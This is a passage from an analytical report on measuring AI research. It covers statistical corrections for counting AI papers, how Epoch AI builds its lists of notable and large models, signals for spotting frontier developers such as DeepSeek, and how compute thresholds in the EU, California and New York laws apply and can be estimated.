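False positives push the estimate up. The readers in the medical review agreed that every paper they kept was relevant, but nobody checked the millions of papers in CSET's two sets. If precision were the same as on arXiv, 79 percent for keywords and 89 percent for the classifier, the keyword set would contain 1.97 million real AI papers and the classifier set 2.41 million. If, in addition, none of the false positives were in both sets, the estimate would fall to 3.5 million.

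Dependence between the searches usually lowers the estimate. The formula assumes that a paper found by one search is no more likely than any other to be found by the second, but a paper with an oddly worded abstract is hard for both to find. If there were 4 million AI papers, and each search found 80 percent of the easy half and 20 percent of the hard half, each would find 2 million papers and they would share 1.36 million, close to the real overlap. The formula would then give a total of 2.9 million, more than a million too few.

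Language, by contrast, raises the estimate, because the classifier can't select the 4 percent of keyword papers that have no English text, which reduces the overlap. Leaving those papers out lowers the estimate from 4.9 million to 4.7 million. Because there are errors in both directions and their sizes haven't been measured, 4.9 million isn't a usable estimate of the field. An estimate for a single country would be riskier still, since its papers might be mostly easy or mostly hard to identify.

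Webster and Kemp argue that even a lower bound is better than no estimate. That is reasonable for their medical review, but the CSET figure isn't a lower bound because it includes false positives.

Epidemiologists use a sounder design that replaces the second search with a random sample that people check. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) calls this sample an anchor stream. Because the sample is random, it can't systematically miss the same cases as the first search. To estimate the total, divide the number of cases found only in the sample by the fraction of the population sampled, then add the number of real cases the first search found. For AI papers, this again means reading many unselected papers.

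### Many machine labels and a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of that reading. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out to get valid confidence intervals from machine labels without assuming anything about how the machine works. A classifier labels every paper, people label a random sample, and the analyst subtracts the classifier's average error in that sample:

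estimated share = machine share in the corpus − (machine share in the sample − human share in the sample)

Suppose a classifier labels 6.0 percent of a million papers as AI. In a random sample of 1,000, it labels 62 as AI and people label 48. The classifier overcounts by 1.4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 4.6 percent, or 46,000 papers. If its errors in the sample were 24 false positives and 10 misses, the margin of error would be about 1.1 points, compared with 1.3 using the human labels alone. The gain is small because the classifier is mediocre. With half as many errors of each kind, the margin would be about 0.8 points.

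If the classifier is bad enough, the interval can be wider than it would be with the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) largely removes this risk by adding a weight, λ:

estimated share = human share in the sample + λ × (machine share in the corpus − machine share in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the classifier. The analyst chooses λ to make the interval as narrow as possible, so a poor classifier gets little weight.

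*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the original method has a smaller variance in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen correction, unless the classifier is perfect. It also compares the methods on people's choices between two chatbots' answers, with human labels for a tenth of the data, or between 40 and 50 choices per pair of chatbots. The 90 percent intervals from Rogan–Gladen were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which makes them nearly useless for a quantity between 0 and 100, while those from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide.

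The human labels still have to come from the actor in question. Fiedler shows that if an analyst reuses one actor's labels for another and adjusts λ to remove the bias, PPI++ becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction and has the same weakness when error rates differ between the actors.

Frontier papers are also hard to sample because they are rare. The 58,764 papers on language model development that Aiken and colleagues found are less than 0.1 percent of a corpus the size of CSET's, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to combine several machine labellers, have people label more of the items whose machine labels are uncertain, and reweight the results so that the estimate stays unbiased. This seems the most promising approach for rare papers, though it helps little with papers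 that every machine labeller rejects with high confidence. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) covers the common case where the same few human labels also have to train the classifier.

### A sensitivity table

These corrections cannot settle which definition is right, but an analyst can rerun the ranking under several definitions and report where it changes. Gao and Wang did this with two alternative ways to identify AI papers and found their main results largely unchanged. But one alternative used the 20 most frequent terms from their original list, so some agreement was likely.

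An example table for CSET's data has definitions in rows and actors in columns. Arrows mark changes from the first row. The last two columns test the ranking against unequal recall by showing how much lower recall would have to be for the lower-ranked actor than for the higher-ranked one before their true counts would be equal, assuming no false positives.

| Definition | China | EU | United States | Recall gap, 1st and 2nd | Recall gap, 2nd and 3rd |
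|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 1st (38%) | 2nd (16%) | 3rd (14%) | 58% | 13% |
| Keywords | 1st (44%) | 2nd (14%) | 3rd (13%) | 68% | 7% |
| Field scores | 1st (41%) | 2nd (14%) | 3rd (13%) | 66% | 7% |
| Research clusters | 1st (35%) | 2nd (15%) | 3rd (13%) | 57% | 13% |
| Leading conferences | 2nd ↓ (25%) | 3rd ↓ (20%) | 1st ↑ (45%) | 44% | 20% |
| All papers, any subject | 1st (39%) | 2nd (14%) | 3rd (13%) | 64% | 7% |

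Unequal recall can't easily explain China's first place in the broad counts. The classifier would have to find EU papers less than half as reliably as Chinese ones, and it probably misses a larger share of Chinese papers because it handles only English text. The order of the EU and the United States is much less certain. Under two of the methods, a 7 percent gap in recall would be enough to make them appear unequal even if they were tied, and the shares are also rounded.

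The bottom row shows the result a method would produce if it picked papers at random. The ranking would be the same as under all four methods, with shares within a few points of theirs. The methods' agreement on who comes first, second and third is therefore no evidence that any of them can identify AI research.

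## Finding frontier developers who publish little

Who leads in AI depends on whether one counts papers or models. Among AI papers from 2024 with a known sector, Stanford HAI credits academia with 68.1 percent and industry with 11.5 percent. Of the 95 notable models from 2025, industry produced 87, academia produced one, five were joint projects, and two came from other kinds of organisation. The United States produced 50 of the models and China 30, although China ranks ahead of the United States in papers.

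The number of papers by companies alone among the 100 most cited AI papers also fell, from 19 for 2022 to six for 2024, while companies' share of notable models kept growing. Papers written with universities are counted separately, which is how Google can appear on seven of the 2024 papers. The count would fall in the same way if companies simply wrote more of their papers with academics.

The model figures understate the role of universities. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, which documents the database behind them, a model counts as a joint project only if industry and academia each supply at least 30 percent of its authors. A model by 80 company researchers and 20 academics would count as industry's. Tsinghua University contributed to four of the 2025 models and the University of Illinois to three. Still, no reasonable change to the rule would bring the 87-to-one ratio close to even.

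### How a model gets on the list

A list of models needs a boundary just as a set of papers does, and Epoch AI's staff draw this one largely by hand. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a documented and trained model is notable if it meets any of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
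- more than a million monthly active users;
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark;
- comparable historical significance;
- comparable importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

The citation test favours developers who publish, but a model with no paper can still qualify through the tests of cost, use or performance. The cost test gets harder to pass over time. Once the most expensive model has cost $500 million, a new one must cost $5 million to qualify this way.

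Epoch AI's published rules aren't entirely consistent. Another page sets the citation threshold at 1,000, and its *Changelog* has no entry for a change in the threshold. *Records* still uses the older, top-five definition of frontier models. By the rules in *Records*, 1,128 of the database's 3,731 models are notable and 138 are frontier models. An analyst who cites either number should say which rule it follows.

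Staff find new models through news coverage, company releases, benchmarks and a weekly automated search. They typically add the most prominent within days, but others can take months, so the count for a year keeps changing after the year ends. A Fudan University summary of an early snapshot of the list gives 40 US models and 15 Chinese ones for 2024. The Next Web (2026) compared that 15 with China's 30 models for 2025 and reported that Chinese output had doubled while US output had grown more modestly. But Stanford HAI, using a snapshot from February 2026, reports that both countries released fewer models in 2025 than in 2024. The 2024 counts in that snapshot must therefore be above 50 for the United States and above 30 for China. China's 2024 count more than doubled because staff later added more models from that year.

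Model versions also complicate the count, because developers release models in several sizes and update them often. Epoch AI prefers to list the version in each family that used the most compute, and adds others if they are notable in their own right. Its list of models that took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train doesn't count fine-tuned variants separately. The list does include OpenAI's o1 and o3, although Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. Treating both as versions of GPT-4o would reduce OpenAI's total from eight to six, and treating Gemini 2.5 Pro as a version of an earlier Gemini would reduce Google's from six to five.

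A stricter or looser rule changes the comparison between countries much more.

| Rule | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10²³ FLOP | Up to September 2025 | 320 | 169 |
| Notable | 2025 only | 50 | 30 |
| At least 10²⁵ FLOP | Up to mid-2025 | 26 | 4 |
| Most capable at the time, on Epoch AI's index | Since 2023 | All | None |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's count of large-scale models, which also lists 45 for the EU and 42 for the United Kingdom. The third row counts each model under its developer's home country and treats all of Google's models as American. The US lead is 1.9 to 1 in the first row and 6.5 to 1 in the third. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes fall below 10²⁵ FLOP but can't confidently rule out. Even if all 22 were Chinese and above that threshold, China's total would only equal the US total.

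Alibaba had 11 notable models in 2025, third behind OpenAI with 19 and Google with 12, and DeepSeek had four, but neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek has a model on the 10²⁵ list. Looser counts can also leave out models. Epoch AI explains that its counts miss more models as a compute threshold falls further behind the frontier, because smaller models are less likely to be notable or publicly documented.

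### What the leading labs hold back

The clearest evidence of a change in publishing concerns Google DeepMind. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that the lab had introduced a six-month embargo on certain papers and required researchers to get several approvals before publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which quotes more of the report, says the embargo covers "strategic" papers on generative AI. One DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Semafor had reported in early 2024 that top AI companies were asking employees to keep their advances secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing.

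Delaying papers and suppressing them affect a lab's publication count differently. Suppose a lab finishes 100 sensitive papers a year at a steady rate. If it starts holding each one for six months, it publishes 50 in the first year and 100 every year after. If it instead suppresses half permanently, it publishes 50 every year. A temporary dip therefore suggests delay, while a lasting fall suggests suppression or a change in what the lab studies.

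Statistics on industry research as a whole are harder to interpret. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that industry funded less than 2 percent of AI papers in 2015 and more than 11 percent in 2020, and that the share then fell by 14 percent. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* finds that the share of papers with an industry author at five leading conferences has also fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. But those conferences published about ten times as many papers in 2024 (12,026) as in 2014 (1,206), so industry's share could fall even while companies published more papers every year. Meanwhile, other researchers have engaged more with industry-funded work.

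Young AI companies publish little. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) describes a preprint by John Ioannidis of Stanford and colleagues on 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion. The team counted journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. It found 2,077 publications, and more than half of the companies had none. Together, the companies accounted for about one in a thousand AI papers in 2025. OpenAI received nearly 40 percent of the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying publications.

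The study's count of eight productive researchers at OpenAI is unreliable because it leaves out blog posts and technical reports released outside the literature, where many AI companies now announce their work. The authorship rule also gives little weight to large teams, since most people on a long author list are neither first nor corresponding author. The study does clearly show how few of these companies a search of the scientific literature would find. It also found that Chinese companies consistently published more than American ones, according to a passage quoted by the blog Roughly Daily, so a count of company papers would tend to overstate the Chinese share of company research.

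Companies also reveal less about the models they do release. Several of the most resource-intensive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have no published parameter count, dataset size or training time. Of the 95 notable models from 2025, 80 were released without training code and only four had open-source training code. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes a study that also found that the industry withholds key information. An outsider can still count such models, but can't easily tell how they differ from their predecessors or who came up with the ideas behind them.

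No public count can include models that a company keeps secret. Epoch AI can list an unreleased model if there is reliable evidence that it exists, which usually means the developer has announced it. The 10²⁵ list includes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training when Epoch AI added it, but the list could not include a finished, better model that its developer never mentioned. A list of models therefore depends on what developers disclose as well as what they build, though they need to disclose much less than they would in a paper.

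### Other places to look

For many frontier developers, the closest thing to a paper is a technical report. These reports help identify companies that release model weights or want credit for their methods, including most of the leading Chinese ones, and their author lists can show who did the work. The report on Meta's Llama 2, for instance, lists 68 people. But Epoch AI has authors' names for only 73 percent of the models in its database. Some of the gaps may be unfinished data entry, but when a developer publishes only an announcement, there are no names to record. Long author lists also rarely distinguish the person who designed the training method from someone who helped with testing.

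System cards work best for finding companies that sell access to closed models, since these companies often describe a model's tests and risks even when they don't disclose how they built it. The cards can arrive late. Fortune (2025) reported that Google published a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model as a public preview. British lawmakers complained that the card lacked substantive detail on external evaluations. For counting developers, a three-week delay is trivial compared with the years that citations take. The more serious problem is that system cards miss developers that don't publish them and models that never reach the public.

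Patents mostly reveal large, established companies with legal departments. The Arkansas researcher Nur Ahmed, quoted by 许, contrasts AI with pharmaceuticals, where a company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent. AI companies often gain little from disclosure. Google patented aspects of the transformer, but according to Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta, nobody pays Google for it. Patent data also lag. The latest three complete years of patents in ETO's *Private-Sector AI Indicators* are typically between three and six years old, so a company could be founded, reach the frontier and fail before the data covered its first year.

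Hiring can reveal a company's plans before it publishes anything. A sudden demand for people who can run very large clusters of chips would be a good sign that a company intends to train a large model. ETO counted AI workers, papers and patents for hundreds of companies, but it urged extreme caution with workforce figures from outside the United States. It last updated its workforce figures in late 2024 and archived the whole dataset in May 2026. The data were also poor at revealing newcomers because ETO's analysts chose which companies to include. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a tracker of job postings, but it covers only Anthropic and OpenAI, which are already well known.

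Chips and data centres show who could train a frontier model, but they reveal more about companies that build their own facilities than about those that rent. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, but that total is a poor measure of frontier work because it counts a building full of training chips the same as one that stores payroll records. Epoch AI's estimates are more useful because they cover the computing power each leading developer uses, whether owned or rented.

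Even good chip data can miss a frontier developer. When Epoch AI looked for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, it began with an exhaustive review of seven companies known to have enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. Anthropic wasn't among them, yet it has five models on the final list. Epoch AI caught such cases by also checking other developers, benchmark leaderboards and popular downloads.

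Chips in China are particularly hard to count, and a count can miss enough of them to supply a frontier developer without noticeably changing the national total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, but domestic production is only part of China's supply. Trade data are consistent with smugglers having brought more than $3 billion of chips into the country through Malaysia. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips. This is less than 1 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, which Stanford HAI puts at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. But it is almost 50 times the 2,048 chips on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model.

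Benchmark results can reveal any developer whose model outsiders can use, whether or not it publishes research, but the analyst has to check the right leaderboards. Epoch AI checked two that focus on Chinese models, CompassRank and CompassArena, as well as the usual English-language ones. Video generation has no standard benchmarks, so for models like OpenAI's Sora, Epoch AI relied on user preferences and what it knew about the developer's resources.

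Download counts are a useful supplement for models with public weights. Stanford HAI's figures from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, would quickly draw attention to a new open developer. Downloads are less useful for ranking the leading developers. Closed models have none, and Google and Meta now account for a relatively small share of Hugging Face downloads, even though Google had more notable models in 2025 than any developer except OpenAI.

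### DeepSeek before 2025

The hedge fund High-Flyer founded DeepSeek in 2023. Many people outside China first heard of the company in January 2025, when it released R1. An analyst checking all these sources could have noticed it much earlier.

| Source | What it would have shown | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | High-Flyer's cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s | Before DeepSeek existed |
| Downloads | Code-writing models with public weights | Late 2023 |
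| Models above 10²³ FLOP | DeepSeek LLM 67B | From late November 2023 |
| Technical reports | Training methods and named researchers | From January 2024 |
| Benchmarks | Strong results for V2, then V3 | From May 2024 |
| System cards | Nothing, since DeepSeek used technical reports | Not before 2025 |
| Company rankings at conferences | No place in the top ten | Not by 2025 |
| Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Nothing | Not by mid-2025 |
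| Patents | Nothing in complete data | About 2026 at the earliest |
| Staff data | Little that an analyst could rely on | No clear date |

In the conference ranking from *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Microsoft Research Asia is first with 612 papers and Alibaba is second with 544. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten. Google has only 57 papers, so the ranking is a poor guide to established frontier developers as well as new ones.

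High-Flyer's chips were the earliest sign, but a weak one. A fund could have wanted them for trading, and many companies bought chips without producing a good model. The technical reports were better evidence because they described working models and named the people who built them. The study of DeepSeek's researchers, described earlier, relied on such papers but appeared more than a year after DeepSeek began publishing them.

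Benchmark scores would have shown how well DeepSeek's models performed for their compute, which the compute lists missed. DeepSeek-V2 took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of the stricter threshold. When Epoch AI tested its method of estimating compute from benchmark scores, the method put V2 at 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That estimate was badly wrong, but it meant that V2 performed like a model trained with several times as much compute. An analyst who compared the two numbers in mid-2024 would have had good reason to watch DeepSeek closely.

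The sources disagree about whether R1 reached the frontier. According to Fudan's summary, it briefly matched the leading US model in February 2025. On Epoch AI's benchmark index, Chinese models have trailed by at least four months since 2023, and by seven months on average. Both measures would have put DeepSeek on a list of developers to watch, but only the first would have put it level with the leaders.

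Identifying DeepSeek early looks easier in hindsight than it was. In 2024 other companies also had chips, public weights and respectable scores, and most of them did not go on to similar success. The 10²⁵ list includes one model from the Saudi oil company Aramco and two from the American start-up Inflection, which isn't among the 20 organisations in Stanford HAI's chart of notable models for 2025. A watchlist built from these sources is likely to contain many false alarms. Checking new technical reports and leaderboards every month would keep it current, and evidence on chips and staff could help show which companies have the means to continue.

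Most of the early evidence also existed because DeepSeek chose to release its weights and explain its methods. If High-Flyer had kept equally good models for its own trading, there would have been no downloads, benchmark scores or technical reports. Outsiders could still have seen the chip purchases and perhaps a few job advertisements, but both would have looked normal for a hedge fund.

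## Using the counts to set and monitor compute thresholds

Lawmakers who regulate frontier developers also have to decide who counts as one, and most have chosen training compute as the test. Like a keyword search, a compute threshold can lose precision by covering models that pose little danger, or lose recall by leaving out capable models that took less compute to train. A threshold is also harder to check, because usually only the developer knows how much compute a training run took, while anyone can see whether an abstract contains "neural network".

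### Where the lines are

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Later training | Fine-tuned versions probably not separate models unless the risk changes significantly | Added to the original run | Added to the original run |
| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million a year for the stricter duties | Over $500 million a year for the stricter duties |
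| Start | August 2025 | In force | January 1, 2027 |

The EU's threshold, which identifies general-purpose models with "systemic risk", is a tenth of the other two. The entry on fine-tuning is based on what Epoch AI understood from discussions in mid-2025, when the EU was still working out how to apply the law.

California's threshold applies only to general-purpose models trained on broad data. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer that spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on pretraining and 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning therefore crosses the threshold, although neither stage would do so alone. On a plain reading, a company could also cross it by adding 2 × 10²⁵ operations to another developer's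 open model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

A company becomes a frontier developer in California once it has "initiated the training of" such a model, according to the National Law Review, so the law can cover a company that has released nothing. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The bill's text, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the company, is under its control, or shares an owner with it. A small laboratory can therefore count as large because of its parent's revenue. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, while those that meet only the compute test publish a simpler transparency report, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

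The version of New York's law that the governor first signed defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for such models, JD Supra reports. It also covered smaller models trained on a larger model's outputs (distillation) if the compute cost more than $5 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a later amendment that replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. The final law also follows California on which models it covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and the law firm Davis Polk confirms that it adds up compute in the same way. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the final definitions.

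Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A draft bill that Anthropic wrote was circulating in Congress in October 2026, with a compute threshold of 10²⁵, the same as the EU's.

### Estimating compute from outside

If a developer reports how large its model and training data are, the calculation is simple:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

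Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters (the model's adjustable internal values) and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens (pieces of text), which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI has the same figure in its list of models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP.

Without those details, an estimator can work from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × operations per second per chip × seconds × utilisation

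Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that training achieves. Suppose 30,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, run for 90 days. At 40 percent utilisation the total is 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations, just under California's threshold, and at 50 percent it is 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is over. A news report might include the number of chips, but it is unlikely to include the utilisation.

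A third approach infers compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to models whose compute is known, reads off the compute that would match the unknown model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. It tested the method by leaving out one known model at a time and estimating its compute. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The method placed two models above the EU's threshold that were in fact below it. It estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which was trained with 7.9 × 10²⁴, and 2.0 × 10²⁵ for a mid-sized Llama 3 model, which was trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴.

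The benchmark method also tends to overestimate the compute used to train newer models. As training methods improve, a model needs less compute to reach a given score, so a curve that fits last year's models gives figures that are too high for this year's. For this reason, Epoch AI did not use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also avoided the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they use extra compute when they answer questions.

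Sometimes the only public evidence of a model's training compute is a remark about its cost. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That range runs almost exactly from the EU's threshold to California's.

The list dates from mid-2025 and covers 33 models. Epoch AI labels the compute estimates for nine of them high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. None of the nine models is from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Outsiders therefore know least about the compute used by the companies that the thresholds are mainly meant to cover.

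### Ten models near a line

Suppose a regulator has estimates for ten models from eight developers, in units of 10²⁵ operations, and the line is at 10.

| Developer | Estimates | Revenue over $500 million? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 36 and 12 | Yes |
| B | 24 and 7 | Yes |
| C | 14 | Yes |
| D | 11 | No |
| E | 8 | No |
| F | 6 | No |
| G | 5.5 | No |
| H | 4 | No |

If the estimates are right, five models from four developers are above the threshold. The next table shows how these counts change if all the estimates are wrong by the same factor.

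| True compute | Models over | Developers over | Large developers over |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of the estimate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half the estimate | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| As estimated | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Twice the estimate | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Three times the estimate | 10 | 8 | 3 |

If the compute estimates are off by a factor of two, the number of developers is two or seven instead of four, depending on the direction of the error. Because of the revenue test, no more than three companies face the stricter duties however low the estimates are, but if the estimates are too high, some large companies escape those duties.

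If errors in the compute estimates are independent, the number of developers above the threshold might hardly change, because some would move above it as others dropped below, but the list of names would still be wrong. Shared errors are likely, though, when most of the estimates come from one method.

The real list is more reliable than this example, at least for counting developers. Its 33 models come from 12 developers, most of which have either a model far above 10²⁵ or a high-precision estimate. Only Aramco and Mistral depend on low-precision estimates within a factor of 2.2 of the threshold. Whether an individual model belongs on the list is much less certain. Taken literally, the company's comparison with GPT-4 would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10²⁴, but Epoch AI assumed the model had used at least as much compute as its predecessor and put it at 1.0 × 10²⁵.

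### How many models are over the lines

Only two models on the mid-2025 list have estimates above 10²⁶. xAI's Grok-3 is at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Claude Opus 4 has a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶, though Epoch AI thought the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10²⁵.

The 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP are not a list of models that the EU regulates. Three of them generate video, and it is unclear whether the EU would treat those as general-purpose models. The AI Act also doesn't cover models available only in other jurisdictions, such as China. It may not apply to models already on the market in August 2025, which include every released model on the list.

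The first two of these caveats and the one about August 2025 come from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which forecasts how many models will pass each compute threshold by the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning assumed that the compute the world uses for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, an average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with the lower given three times the weight. They assigned 40 percent of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that. The largest model each year received between 5 and 50 percent of the training compute. The simulation then divided the training compute among size bands, with about 90 percent going to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and drew models at random until it had used up each band's share.

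| End of year | Total over 10²⁵ | Total over 10²⁶ | New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The figures in brackets are 90 percent intervals.

The last column is for a relative threshold, which moves up whenever somebody trains a larger model. A regulator might require reports on any model trained in the next three months that comes within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. Kumar and Manning emphasise how stable this count is, but the contrast in the table looks greater than it is because the first two columns are running totals and the last counts only new models. Over the four years, the relative rule would cover about 60 new models, compared with about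 142 over 10²⁵ and 81 over 10²⁶. The yearly number of new models over 10²⁵ would rise from 22 to 48, while the number covered by the relative rule would stay at about 15.

A relative rule gives a regulator a stable workload, but it has two drawbacks. The regulator must know the size of the largest training run, which may be secret, and models can drop out of oversight without becoming any safer. If Grok-3 is the largest model, the threshold is 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a later model uses 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold rises to 1.5 × 10²⁶ and a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is no longer covered. Kumar and Manning say the choice between absolute and relative thresholds depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. Epoch AI's frontier label, the top ten models by compute at release, is also relative, which suits a historical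 dataset better than a safety law.

The forecast's validation is weaker than it looks. Kumar and Manning ran their model on 2020 to 2023 and found that every observed count fell within its 90 percent interval, which they call considerable evidence for the later intervals. But they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, so this didn't test it on new years. Their forecast of 23 models over 10²⁵ by the end of 2024 was also close to the 24 that Epoch AI had found, but Kumar and Manning had set that year's largest model to its known size.

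Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly projects about 30 notable models over 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. The middle scenario reaches 235 by 2030. The two forecasts roughly agree, but both use Epoch AI's list of notable models, so any gap in that list would affect both. Epoch AI also counts only new training runs. Its projection counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3, but a law might count them as two.

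### Anthropic's disclosure

Kaplan's article also includes the disclosure, mentioned earlier, that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the article adds that many used "considerably less", and McCandlish clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training. That clarification rules out the simplest explanation for why outsiders' estimates are higher, which is that Anthropic counted only pretraining.

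The same discussion shows how an estimate could be so far off. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of model sizes, had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to pretrain. After the disclosure he revised three of his assumptions together:

| Assumption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters active for each token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
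| Chips' worth of compute (Nvidia H100s) | 50,000 | 25,000 |

With the earlier formula, the first set gives 6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion), or 3.0 × 10²⁶. The second gives 7.3 × 10²⁵. The number of chips only halved, but the total fell to about a quarter because Nesov now thinks Anthropic used 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, and chips of that generation perform about half as many 16-bit operations per second. California's threshold counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations the same way, so a developer's choice of number format could determine whether a training run crosses it.

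Anthropic did not give a figure for each model, so nobody can simply correct the public counts. By a rough calculation, 11 to 17 models would exceed 10²⁶ at the end of 2026, instead of 24, if every model used half as much compute as Kumar and Manning forecast. The range depends on how one interpolates between their thresholds. But one company's disclosure is weak evidence for correcting everyone's estimates by the same factor.

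Models can advance the frontier without legally being "frontier models" in California or New York. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer in both states, because a company needs only one model above the threshold, and "most" leaves room for a few larger ones. Nesov thinks the largest Claude models probably used more than 10²⁶ operations. A monitor could therefore correctly identify which companies are covered even with bad estimates for most of their models.

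### Is compute still a good test?

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, which is true of few other measures. A company planning a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations knows it will cross California's threshold months before anyone can test the model. Compute is also a single number that correlates with capability, and a high threshold exempts nearly all other developers. Kumar and Manning cite earlier work that defends thresholds on these grounds, as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny.

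The number of companies a compute threshold exempts depends on where it is set. David Sacks objected that the 10²⁵ threshold in Anthropic's draft federal bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. The forecasts partly support him, since they project about three times as many models over 10²⁵ as over 10²⁶ at the end of 2026. But only 12 developers were over the threshold in mid-2025, far from most of Silicon Valley, and many of the additional models will come from the same companies. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would satisfy his objection but would miss many of the Claude models that Kaplan describes.

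Algorithmic progress is the main reason to doubt any fixed compute threshold. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A model that needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁶ next year, which is California's threshold, and about 3 × 10²⁵ the year after. The law would then no longer apply to the model, though it would be just as dangerous. backslashN argues that this threatens international agreements too. One proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish algorithmic advances because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If clusters too small to be inspected are enough, somebody could use the published advances undetected.

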